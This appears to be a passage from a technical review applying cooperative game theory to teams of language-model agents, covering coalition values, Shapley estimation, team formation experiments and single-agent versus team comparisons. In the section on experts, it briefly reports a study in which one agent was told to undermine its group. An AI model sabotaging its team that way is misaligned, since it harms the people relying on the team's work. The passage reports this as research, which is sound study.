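The proofs and algorithms so far take the agents' skills and the coalitions' values as given. With teams of AI agents, someone has to measure these values by running the teams on tasks. Each team needs many runs because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measured every coalition of some small teams by removing agents in every combination and running the rest on 100 problems, three times each. For five agents on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, that meant 31 coalitions and 9,300 runs. The same design for 20 agents would take about 315 million runs, or nearly 600 years if each run took one minute and they ran one after another.

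Even then the values would be noisy. If a team succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 300 independent runs has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If all 184,756 teams of ten were equally good, the highest measured rate would still be about 13 points above the true one. A search for the best partition using measured values therefore tends to pick overrated teams.

Asking a language model to predict how a team would do without some of its members takes less computation. On PlanCraft it used about a fifth of the tokens (the units of text that models process), but Lu and colleagues found that the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. With a coordinating agent in charge, all four models' predictions of coalition values were less accurate than always guessing the average. The strongest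 model they tested, GPT-5.4, did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

### Predicting the values of untested teams

*Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) studies when an algorithm can predict the values of untested coalitions from a sample. The algorithm receives the values of coalitions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which it need not know, and must output a game of the same class as the original, such as another skill game. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a game that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of coalitions, weighted by that distribution.

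For a class of H possible games, a sample of

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

coalitions is enough, provided that the algorithm can find a game that fits all of them. A game that is wrong about a share ε of coalitions fits m random ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so a large enough sample probably rules out every bad game.

By this measure, skill games need little data. With 20 agents, five skills and three tasks worth 1 each, 115 yes-or-no entries describe the game. If ε and δ are both 5%, about 1,650 of the million coalitions are enough.

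The difficulty is finding a game that fits. Balcan and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that skill games are computationally hard to learn in general, even if the algorithm knows the tasks and their required skills, or knows the agents' skills but not the tasks. Unknown skills are a problem even with a single task that needs three skills, such as coding, retrieval and verification. A team succeeds if it includes at least one agent with each skill, so the game is a logical formula with three clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of agents joined by "or". Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed in 1988 that learning such formulas is intractable under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP. Balcan and colleagues use this result for a different class of games.

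That result applies only if the algorithm must output a formula of the same form. Without this restriction, a fast algorithm can learn the three-skill game. It lists every group of at most three agents, crosses off each group that lies inside a failed team, and predicts success for any team that contains a remaining group. Twenty agents form 1,350 such groups, which raises the sample bound to about 18,800 coalitions.

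Balcan and colleagues also say that "conjunctive" skill games are efficiently learnable if the agents' skills are known. It is unclear from their wording whether this covers games that count completed tasks, but a simple method works for single-task games. It starts by assuming the task needs every skill, and whenever a team succeeds, it crosses off the skills that team lacks. For example, if {a1,a3} from the four-agent example succeeds, the task does not need retrieval. For ten possible skills, about 200 observed teams are enough, however many agents there are.

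| Game | Efficiently learnable in its own form? |
|---|---|
| Team earns the sum of the numbers on its members' links | yes |
| Threshold task game | yes |
| Voting game with one quota | yes |
| Voting game with two or more quotas | no |
| Single-task skill game with known agent skills | yes |
| Skill game in general | no |
| Flow through a network whose links are the agents | only from samples that are single paths |

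The "no" entries depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

Low average error is a weak guarantee for coalition structure generation. With 20 agents, if 5% of the coalition values are wrong, about 52,000 coalitions are affected, and a search for the maximum will tend to pick the overestimated ones. The guarantee also covers only coalitions like those in the sample, so records of pairs at work give no information about a task that takes three agents.

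### Payments that are probably stable

Stable payments are easier to learn than coalition values. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for any game, a modest sample of coalitions is enough to find payments that a new coalition from the same distribution will probably have no reason to reject. Their method finds the smallest total payment that gives every sampled coalition at least its value. This total is never more than the smallest total that would satisfy all coalitions, because it only has to satisfy the sampled ones. If the core is non-empty, the full group's value is therefore enough to cover it.

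The method doesn't need to learn the game because it only has to set n payments. At most n of the sampled coalitions determine those payments, and dropping any of the others would not change them. After m samples, the chance that the next sampled coalition could gain by leaving is therefore at most n/(m + 1) on average, or 5% for 20 agents and 399 samples. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) extends the approach to other kinds of game and also finds that the complexity of the problem is at most proportional to the number of agents.

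Suppose the sample from the four-agent example contains only {a1,a3}, {a2} and {a4}, worth 5, 2 and 2. Paying 2.5 each to a1 and a3 and 2 each to a2 and a4 satisfies all three coalitions. But a1 and a4 would receive 4.5 in total, and they could earn 11 by forming a coalition. Balcan and colleagues argue that past coalitions are a reasonable guide to future ones. That is less convincing for self-interested agents, who look for profitable coalitions rather than forming them at random.

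### Sampling orders to estimate the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents can join, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) use each sampled order for all n agents, computing n coalition values to get one contribution per agent.

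In the four-agent example, a1 adds 0 in 18 of the 24 orders, 5 in two and 9 in four. Its Shapley value is 23/12, about 1.92, and an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.35.

Earlier error estimates held exactly only as the number of samples grew without limit. Maleki and colleagues give two formulas that hold for any finite number. To estimate one agent's value to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

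- r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) orders, if the agent's contributions span a range of r; or
- σ² / (δε²) orders, if their variance is σ².

Suppose 20 agents face a single task worth 1, so the average Shapley value is 0.05. Estimating an average agent's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 orders by the range formula and 9,500 by the variance formula. Each order uses 20 coalition values, so the totals are about 369,000 and 190,000 values, compared with about a million for an exact calculation. Sampling saves far more in larger groups, because the required number of orders grows slowly. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) gives a version of the range formula that covers all the agents at once. For the same accuracy, it requires about 33,400 orders for 20 agents and 53,000 for 1,000.

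The same paper warns against confusing the range of coalition values with the range of an agent's contributions, r. If coalition values span a range of R, an agent could add anything from −R to R, so r can be as large as 2R. The formula then requires four times as many orders as it would if r were R. In skill games with positive weights, r is at most R, because joining a team never lowers its value.

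Sampling more orders cannot correct systematic errors in the coalition values, such as those from a language model that overrates small teams. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if every value may be off by up to some amount, the Shapley estimate may be off by up to twice that amount, on top of the sampling error, because each contribution is the difference between two values.

### Removing one agent at a time

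The leave-one-out method takes much less computation than sampling. It credits each agent with the full group's value minus the group's value without that agent, so it needs only n + 1 coalition values for n agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to train language-model agents. It masks one agent in the record of a finished run and treats the drop in reward as an approximation of that agent's Shapley value.

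The leave-one-out approximation undervalues agents who can replace each other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents who all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14. Removing any one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. In the four-agent example, leave-one-out also gives everyone zero, because any three agents still earn 11. When two agents are both indispensable, it overvalues them, crediting each with the whole value.

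Lu and colleagues nevertheless found that leave-one-out identified the agents that mattered most to a system's performance about as well as methods that test many coalitions, at 1/12 to 1/2 of the cost. Their agents had distinct roles, so one could probably stand in for another less often. Finding a bottleneck is also easier than dividing the earnings, because the credits do not have to add up to a particular total.

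### Language models that negotiate their own pay

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets language-model agents work out how much credit each deserves. In its simplest test, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever that lets the other leave a room and earn 10. Neither can earn anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each half of the net gain of 9. The agent who leaves should therefore transfer 5.5 to the other, which covers the 1 lost and a 4.5 share of the gain.

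The agents reason and bargain in three steps:

1. Before acting, each agent judges whether its plan helps or harms the others and offers or requests payment accordingly.
2. After the task, each estimates what it contributed from the record of what happened.
3. The agents then negotiate how to divide the reward.

The second step calculates each agent's leave-one-out contribution to the full group, not a Shapley value as its name suggests. The formula averages over all coalitions, but it uses this same contribution for each one. In the lever game this gives each agent 9, which adds up to twice what they can share, so the bargaining has to close the gap.

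In a harder test, four agents must defeat a monster within ten turns. Attacking earns an agent 2 points, while healing teammates or drawing the monster's attacks earns only 0.5. Agents who only negotiated mostly attacked. At the easiest level, they blocked 300 points of damage over three games, compared with 5,100 for agents using the full method. Judging by the damage totals, agents using the full method beat the monster in eight of nine games across three difficulty levels, while agents who only negotiated never did.

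The evidence that the agents divided rewards fairly is weaker. Hua and colleagues compare each agent's negotiated share with an "expected" share. In the two levels checked for this report, the expected share is the agent's portion of all damage dealt, healed and blocked, averaged over three games. This measures visible activity. No team played with a member missing, so it doesn't directly measure how much each agent improved the team's results. The full method's shares differed from the expected ones by 1.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a version without the second step. Giving every agent 25% would have differed by 2.0.

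They also tried the method in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. They compared each role's share with a range based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator project, three of the six roles received shares outside their range. The chief technology officer got 25%, above its maximum of 11.7%, and the programmer got 25%, below its minimum of 30.9%.

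### The worth of a skill document

In recent work on language-model agents, a "skill" often means a document of instructions, examples and scripts that an agent reads before a task. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) estimates what each part of such a document adds to an agent's performance. The players in its game are the parts of one document, so the results do not measure what different agents' skills are worth to a team.

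With 50 parts, 40 test tasks and only ten sampled orders, comparing two ways of removing a part by direct sampling would take 40,800 agent runs. Li and colleagues make two changes that, by their formula, cut this to about 1,900. They test each order on the same eight tasks throughout, so that easy and hard tasks do not distort the comparison between one step and the next. They also stop adding parts once the score is close to that of the full document.

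Some orders of adding parts make no sense because a rule may refer to a script that the document does not yet contain, so the method adds a part only after the parts it depends on. Removing a part shortens the text the model reads, so on one benchmark the researchers also replaced removed parts with neutral filler of the same length. The difference between the two results shows how much the extra length lowers performance.

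The estimated values of all the parts add up to between 95% and 104% of the improvement from the document's contents, while leave-one-out totals range from −10 to 4.4 times that improvement. The estimated values match the improvement closely largely because, for any order of the parts, the contributions add up to the last score minus the first, whether or not the method divides credit correctly.

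Pruning is a better test of the estimated values. Li and colleagues removed parts in order from lowest value to highest and measured performance on new tasks. Scores stayed higher than when they ranked the parts by leave-one-out, by a language model's judgment or at random. They also had an editor shorten each document using the estimated values. The table shows scores on four benchmarks, with 95% confidence intervals in the last column.

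| Benchmark | Score without document | Score with document | Text kept after editing | Change in score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 48.3% | 65.0% | 96% | −4.8 points (−14.5 to 4.8) |
| Office documents | 51.2% | 69.8% | 80% | +1.2 (−7.0 to 9.3) |
| Spreadsheets | 27.5% | 78.7% | 57% | 0.0 (−5.0 to 5.0) |
| Simulated household tasks | 88.3% | 96.7% | 42% | −1.6 (−9.4 to 4.7) |

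Li and colleagues call the compression lossless, but the intervals are wide enough to include a loss of several points. On the mathematics questions, the editor removed only 4% of the text, so that result is weak evidence about compression.

### When each extra agent adds less

Before the work starts, a system can estimate what each agent would add and call only those worth their cost, instead of dividing credit afterward. This works well when the value function is submodular, meaning an agent never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller team within it.

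The number of skills a team covers is a submodular function, so an agent never adds more skills to a team than it would add to a subset of that team. In the four-agent example, a2 adds two skills when it starts a team, one when it joins a1, who already codes, and none when it joins a team that has both coding and retrieval.

Tasks that need several skills together do not follow this pattern. For the task that needs coding and verification, a3 adds nothing alone but adds 5 when it joins a1. If that is the only task, a method that starts with no agents and adds one at a time stops immediately and misses the team of a1 and a3, because no agent earns anything alone.

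### Eslami's simulation

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) tested a router of this kind in a simulation without language models. The router adds agents one at a time, each time choosing the agent that raises the team's value most, and stops when that gain no longer exceeds the cost of calling the agent.

Each of eight simulated agents is strong in one of six skills, has a 50% chance of a moderate second skill, and is weak in the rest. The skills have random weights in each of 500 tasks. A team's level in a skill is that of its best member, and the weighted average of those levels determines the quality of its work. Each team incurs a penalty of 0.05 per agent, plus another that grows with the number of pairs in the team and reaches 0.16 for all eight agents.

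| Method | Average utility | Average team size | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 0.262 | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Random team | 0.453 | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| One-at-a-time router | 0.671 | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Best team | 0.675 | 1.97 | 100% |

The full team of eight agents did poorly largely because of the chosen costs. Quality cannot exceed 0.89, and calling all eight agents costs 0.56, so the full team could never earn more than 0.33. Eslami acknowledges that the set-up favours small teams almost by construction. Unlike a skill game, the set-up also gives partial credit for partial coverage.

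Eslami therefore varied the assumptions. The router stayed above 99% of the best utility when agents' skills overlapped more or when the costs changed. A bonus for particular pairs of agents, which violates submodularity, reduced this to as little as 66%. Random errors in the value estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, reduced it to 79%. The router chose the exact best team in 87.5% of cases without such errors, but in only 3.5% with the largest ones. Both results matter in practice because measured values for real agents would contain errors, and complementary skills are the usual reason for forming a team.

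Two known theorems guarantee good results for submodular functions, but neither covers Eslami's router. The first applies when adding agents never lowers the value and team size has a fixed limit. In that case, repeatedly adding the agent that raises the value most reaches at least 63% of the optimum. Eslami's router has no size limit, and extra agents can lower its utility. The second theorem covers an algorithm that considers each agent once and randomly keeps or drops it according to the estimated gains. This algorithm averages at least half the optimum if no team has negative utility. The router differs from this algorithm because it never drops an agent.

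This can matter even when returns diminish. Suppose ten specialists are worth 1 each and their values add up. A generalist is worth 1.1 but interferes with the specialists so much that any team containing it is worth only 1.1. The router picks the generalist first and stops at 1.1, although the ten specialists together are worth 10.

Eslami also proves that, under submodularity, an agent's Shapley value lies between what it adds to all the other agents and what it adds on its own. What it adds to any partial team lies in the same range, so the router's estimate can differ from the Shapley value by at most the width of the range. In the one task he checked, the widths ran from 0.46 to 0.65, nearly as large as the average utility of the best team.

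The simulation chooses one team for one task and leaves everyone else idle, so it does not test coalition structure generation, where the best team for one task may use agents that are needed more for other tasks. In the four-agent example, the router could pick {a2,a4}, as Shehory and Kraus's greedy method can, and the total would again be 16 instead of 22.

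## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Eslami's router chose a team for simulated agents, whereas Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let real language models choose their own teams and checked whether the resulting partitions were stable.

### Language models that pick their own teams

The study treats team formation as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own coalition. The researchers look for Nash-stable partitions, as Gourvès and Monaco did in skill games. Nash stability rules out any move an agent would prefer, even if the receiving coalition would refuse it. Individual stability is a weaker condition that rules out such a move only if it leaves every member of the receiving coalition at least as well off.

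The game has six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. Guo and colleagues gave each agent a capability profile of scores from 0 to 1 in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, based on 100 benchmark questions per skill. The first GPT-4 agent, for example, scored 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76.

The value of a team of k agents is the average of the highest member score on each of the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3. This penalty is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two, 0.63 for three and 0.91 for four. The members share the value equally.

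Each episode concerns one question and runs as follows:

1. The agents see the current partition and the question.
2. Each agent considers whether to stay or move, and one agent at a time may move.
3. The episode ends when nobody wants to move, or after 30 rounds.
4. The researchers ask each agent three times about every possible move and take the majority answer. If no agent prefers a move, they count the partition as Nash-stable.

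The Coalition-of-Thought prompting protocol instructs an agent to list the members' capabilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would do, consider coordination costs and then state a preference. The experiments compared it with five other methods, running 400 episodes of each.

| Method | Stable partitions | Accuracy of answers | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
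| Random teams | 28.3% | 58% | not applicable |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 72% | 0.64 |
| Greedy matching | 52.1% | 69% | 0.71 |
| Chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning) | 58.4% | 75% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several chains of thought | 62.7% | 77% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 81% | 0.86 |

Consistency is how often a model gives the same preference when asked again. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps reduced the protocol's stability by 7.8 percentage points, while removing the step about coordination costs reduced it by 2.4 points. Stability also fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

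### Why nobody should team up under the formula

Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). They compare the first two agents with all three and conclude that coordination costs outweigh the full group's better coverage. The result changes when the comparison includes agents working alone.

| Coalition | Average best score | Cost | Value | Value per member |
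|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1} | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| {a2} | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| {a3} | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| {a1,a2} | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| {a1,a3} | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| {a2,a3} | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| {a1,a2,a3} | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Each agent earns more alone than any pair earns in total, so the only stable partition is everyone working alone. This partition is also the best, with a total of 0.95.

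Under this formula, any team of two or more agents has a lower value than the combined value of its members working alone, whatever their skills. A team's best score on a skill is at most the sum of its members' scores on that skill, so its average best score is at most the sum of their averages. Its cost, 0.15 × k^1.3, is higher than 0.15 × k, the total cost of its members working alone. In a skill game, merging can be worthwhile because some tasks yield value only when several skills are present together, but the formula includes no such tasks.

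In the experiment, the six agents would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 each working alone. They would earn at most 0.19 each in pairs and less in trios, and teams of four or more would have negative values. Any agent in a team would gain by leaving, so the only Nash-stable partition puts each agent in its own coalition.

But the agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average, with 2.1 members each. If every agent ended up alone in a share f of episodes, the average number of coalitions would be at least 6f + (1 − f), so f could be at most 36%. So at least half of the partitions that the study counts as stable were unstable under its own formula.

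The study's account of the models' errors does not explain this. The study estimates that the models reliably pick the better of two coalitions when the values per member differ by more than a threshold of about 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. For every agent, the gap between working alone and joining any team was more than 0.3, which is above all three thresholds.

The result for greedy matching is also puzzling. An agent that always moved to the coalition with the highest value per member would leave its team immediately, so after at most six moves every agent would be alone and the partition would be stable. But the reported stability rate for greedy matching is 52.1%.

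This is probably because the final check relies on the models' stated preferences rather than the formula. In one episode the paper calls stable, the first GPT-4 agent joined two others because its mathematical ability would complement their factual knowledge. Its value under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

Stability here means only that the models have stopped requesting moves. A model that always answered "stay" would score 100% with any partition, including the worst one. The 14.8-point gain over chain-of-thought prompting is evidence that the protocol makes the models' preferences steadier, but it does not show that they found better teams.

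### A stability bound that uses the data it is meant to predict

Guo and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance of reaching a stable partition. They assume that a typical episode has about five close decisions, which agents make consistently with probability 0.86, and ten easy ones, with probability 0.98. A final factor, γ, is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With γ = 0.90, the bound is

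0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed rate of 73.2% is well above this, but the comparison is a weak test because the researchers measured both the consistency of 0.86 and γ = 0.90 in the same experiments. Their theory guarantees only that γ is at least about 0.38, and using that value would lower the bound to about 0.15.

Even 0.38 is too high. It depends on the smallest difference between the values an agent can get from two coalitions, which the paper gives as 0.08. But the first GPT-4 agent gets 0.190 with the second Claude agent and 0.185 with the first Claude agent, a difference of 0.005. Using 0.005, the guaranteed γ is about 0.03 and the bound is about 1%.

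The bound also assumes that decisions are independent. Consistency and stability were strongly linked across the prompting methods, but both measures come from repeatedly asking the models about their preferences. Other factors also affect stability. At a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the protocol had the same consistency as the standard prompt (0.64) but reached stability in 54.3% of episodes, compared with 41.8% for the standard prompt.

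### Whether the teams did real work

The models answered 200 real questions, and each method used every question twice. A coalition's answer was the majority vote of its members, and the accuracy figures do not subtract any coordination cost.

Accuracy rose with average team size, contrary to the formula. When Guo and colleagues lowered the cost coefficient from 0.15 to 0.10, the average team grew from 2.1 to 2.4 members and accuracy rose from 81% to 83%. When they raised it to 0.20, the average team shrank to 1.8 members and accuracy fell to 76%. They do not report a condition in which every agent worked alone, so it is unclear how much the teams improved on single agents.

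Groups that mixed the three models reached 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for groups of only GPT-4 agents, 74% for only Claude and 68% for only Llama. Skill coverage could explain this gain, since Claude was strongest on facts and Llama on logic. Majority voting could also explain it, because models that make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors even if none of them is a specialist.

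### One agent compared with a team

To find out whether a team is worth having, researchers need to give a single agent the same task and a similar budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this in 260 configurations with GPT, Gemini and Claude models. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents:

- independent agents, whose answers a final step combines without checking them;
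- a centralized team, in which a coordinator assigns and reviews the work;
- a decentralized team, whose members debate with each other;
- a hybrid team, which has a coordinator and also lets members talk to each other.

The table shows average success rates. The changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about +81%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
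|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

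Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3%.

Skill coverage cannot explain these differences. In the main tests, all the agents in a team ran the same model with the same tools, so a single agent had every skill the team had. In a skill game, the team and the single agent would tie on a task whose value counts only once. The team could not do worse, because adding agents never lowers a coalition's value when tasks have positive weights.

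The results depended more on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, place the blocks and craft the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the crafting was needed.

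Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their regression, which uses standardized units, the benefit of adding agents has a coefficient of 0.040 that falls by 0.236 for each unit of single-agent success and reaches zero at about 45%. But the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the threshold is imprecise. The 0.236 decline is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

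The averages only partly fit the rule. Decentralized teams did better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, while centralized teams did much worse than single agents on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34% of the time. The command-line and software tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

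Their regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse with newer models. On web research, it chose the hybrid team for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but another team did better each time. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. Teams can therefore still help newer models, at least on tasks that the models often fail alone.

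### What coordination costs

Kim and colleagues measured coordination in reasoning turns, where one turn is a round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Extra turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

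They fit these figures with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

for n agents. The exponent is above 1, so doubling the size of a team more than doubles its turns. The main data cover only one to four agents, and the formula's prediction of about 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation.

When the budget is fixed, a system that takes more turns has fewer reasoning tokens for each one. The systems had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, or about 670 per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralized or decentralized teams, and five times as many as hybrid teams. The researchers matched the reasoning budgets, so the teams presumably used their extra tokens on messages and repeated context.

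One benefit of coordination is that agents can check each other's work. In the researchers' analysis of execution records, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by 4.4. These factors estimate the extra work that errors cause. The effect on results was smaller, with independent teams failing about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

Guo and colleagues' exponent of 1.3 describes value lost, on a scale where a perfect answer earns 1, while Kim and colleagues' exponent of 1.724 describes turns. Neither is a general law of coordination overhead. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while returns for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five in centralized teams.

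*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a different pattern for building web applications. As agents were added, the number of tokens each one used fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The total is the number of agents times the tokens each uses, so a team of eight may not use the fewest tokens overall. For example, if four agents used 100 units each and eight used 60 each, the totals would be 400 and 480. Fewer tokens per agent can mean that each agent does a smaller part of the job.

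Single agents also matched or beat teams given the same number of thinking tokens when questions took several linked steps of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found this with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The proposed explanation is the data processing inequality from information theory. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text its sender worked from, so passing work between agents can lose information but not add any.

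A single agent can also cover many skills by reading instructions for each as needed, which avoids messages between agents but makes choosing the right skill harder. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that an agent can choose reliably among only a limited number of skills, and attributes most of the decline in reliability to skills that are easy to confuse. In a skill game, by contrast, an agent can have any number of skills without getting worse at using them.

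### Having an expert and using one

A skill game gives a team credit for a skill if at least one member has it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Their teams of four models, with no assigned roles, discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In some tests the researchers controlled who had the expertise. For example, teams had to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival after a yacht fire, and only one agent received the reasoning behind the official ranking. The teams did substantially worse than that agent alone. Telling them who the expert was helped only a little, even with prompts designed to make the other agents defer to it.

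On five question-answering benchmarks, teams that included models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, which Pappu and colleagues define separately for each question. This is a demanding comparison because a weaker model sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails, but it is the right one for testing the skill-game assumption that a team has every skill its members have.

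The conversations suggest that the teams fell short because members tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others' views. Teams that compromised more did worse, as did larger teams. The final vote adds to the problem, since an expert who persuades no one has one vote in four.

The same tendency also protected teams against sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to undermine the group, performance barely fell, because the other agents diluted its influence as well. Always following the supposed expert would make better use of that agent's skill but leave the team more exposed if the agent were wrong or hostile.

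Skill coverage therefore predicted better results than these teams achieved. A team's value depended on whether its members used the skill, which depended on how they reached a decision.

### Choosing models that complement each other

Mixed teams give a more direct test, since different models can have different strengths. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. All seven centralized teams did worse than a uniform team of the stronger model, by 12.6 percentage points on average. The six decentralized teams did better by 2 points on average, a small difference given that a single success rate near 50% on the benchmark's 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points.

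Centralized teams that combined strong and weak models from the same family did better when the strong model did the work and the weak one coordinated than when the roles were reversed. This was true for GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the differences were only 2 to 5 points. The paper reports two success rates for the uniform Claude team, 32% and 43%, so the best mixed Claude team, at 42%, was either clearly better or slightly worse.

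In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for models that fail on different questions. They chose teams of three from 11 small open models, using a score that combined the members' accuracy with two measures of how differently they answered.

One of these measures, Yule's Q, shows whether two models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If both are right on 60 and both wrong on 20, then Q = (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/(60 × 20 + 10 × 10) ≈ 0.85. If both are right on only 50 and both wrong on 10, Q is about 0.11. At least one model is then right on 90 questions instead of 80, so a good way of combining their answers could get more questions right.

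On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the chosen teams averaged 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen for accuracy alone and 71.94% for random teams, so most of the benefit of careful selection came from picking accurate models. The first two methods chose different teams on only three of these benchmarks, where the average gain over selecting for accuracy alone was 1.87 points. On six other benchmarks, the gain was 0.31 points.

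The best single model, sampled three times with a majority vote, also scored 71.94%, so three different models did better than three attempts by one model. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, scored 79.12% alone. The test is weak evidence about skill coverage, because each model answered every question independently with a single letter. No question required one model to supply a skill that another lacked, and the gains came from correcting errors.

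Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *You're Hired*. They chose teams of four from two pools, one with ten versions of the same small model trained on different data and the other with 32 varied models. Their selection methods included testing each model on ten benchmarks and choosing the four with the most different, or the most similar, score profiles.

The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In routing, a language model sends each question to the team member whose description best fits it. In refinement, the members take turns criticizing and revising a shared draft.

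| Pool and method | Most different profiles | Most similar profiles | Random team | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, routing | 37.2% | 64.9% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 10 models, refinement | 12.2% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 65.6% |
| 32 models, routing | 77.5% | 14.7% | 49.6% | 82.9% |
| 32 models, refinement | 80.6% | 58.7% | 69.8% | 82.9% |

Teams with different profiles did better than teams with similar profiles in the larger pool and worse in the smaller one. The best single model beat both kinds of team in every row. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, different profiles did worse even in the larger pool, where routing scored 46.0% with different profiles and 60.0% with similar ones.

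The method compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their levels, so a model that is weak at everything can look like an ideal partner even though it would add little to the skills the team covers. A fairer test would choose the team whose best member on each skill scores highest, as Guo and colleagues' formula does, but Cao and colleagues did not try this.

Some selected teams beat the best single model. Four models from the larger pool, chosen because their written descriptions differed most, reached 87.9% on GSM8K with refinement but 21.7% with routing. This coalition's value depended on how its members worked together, which a characteristic function cannot express. A list of skills, or even a measured value for every team, is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the method of collaboration.

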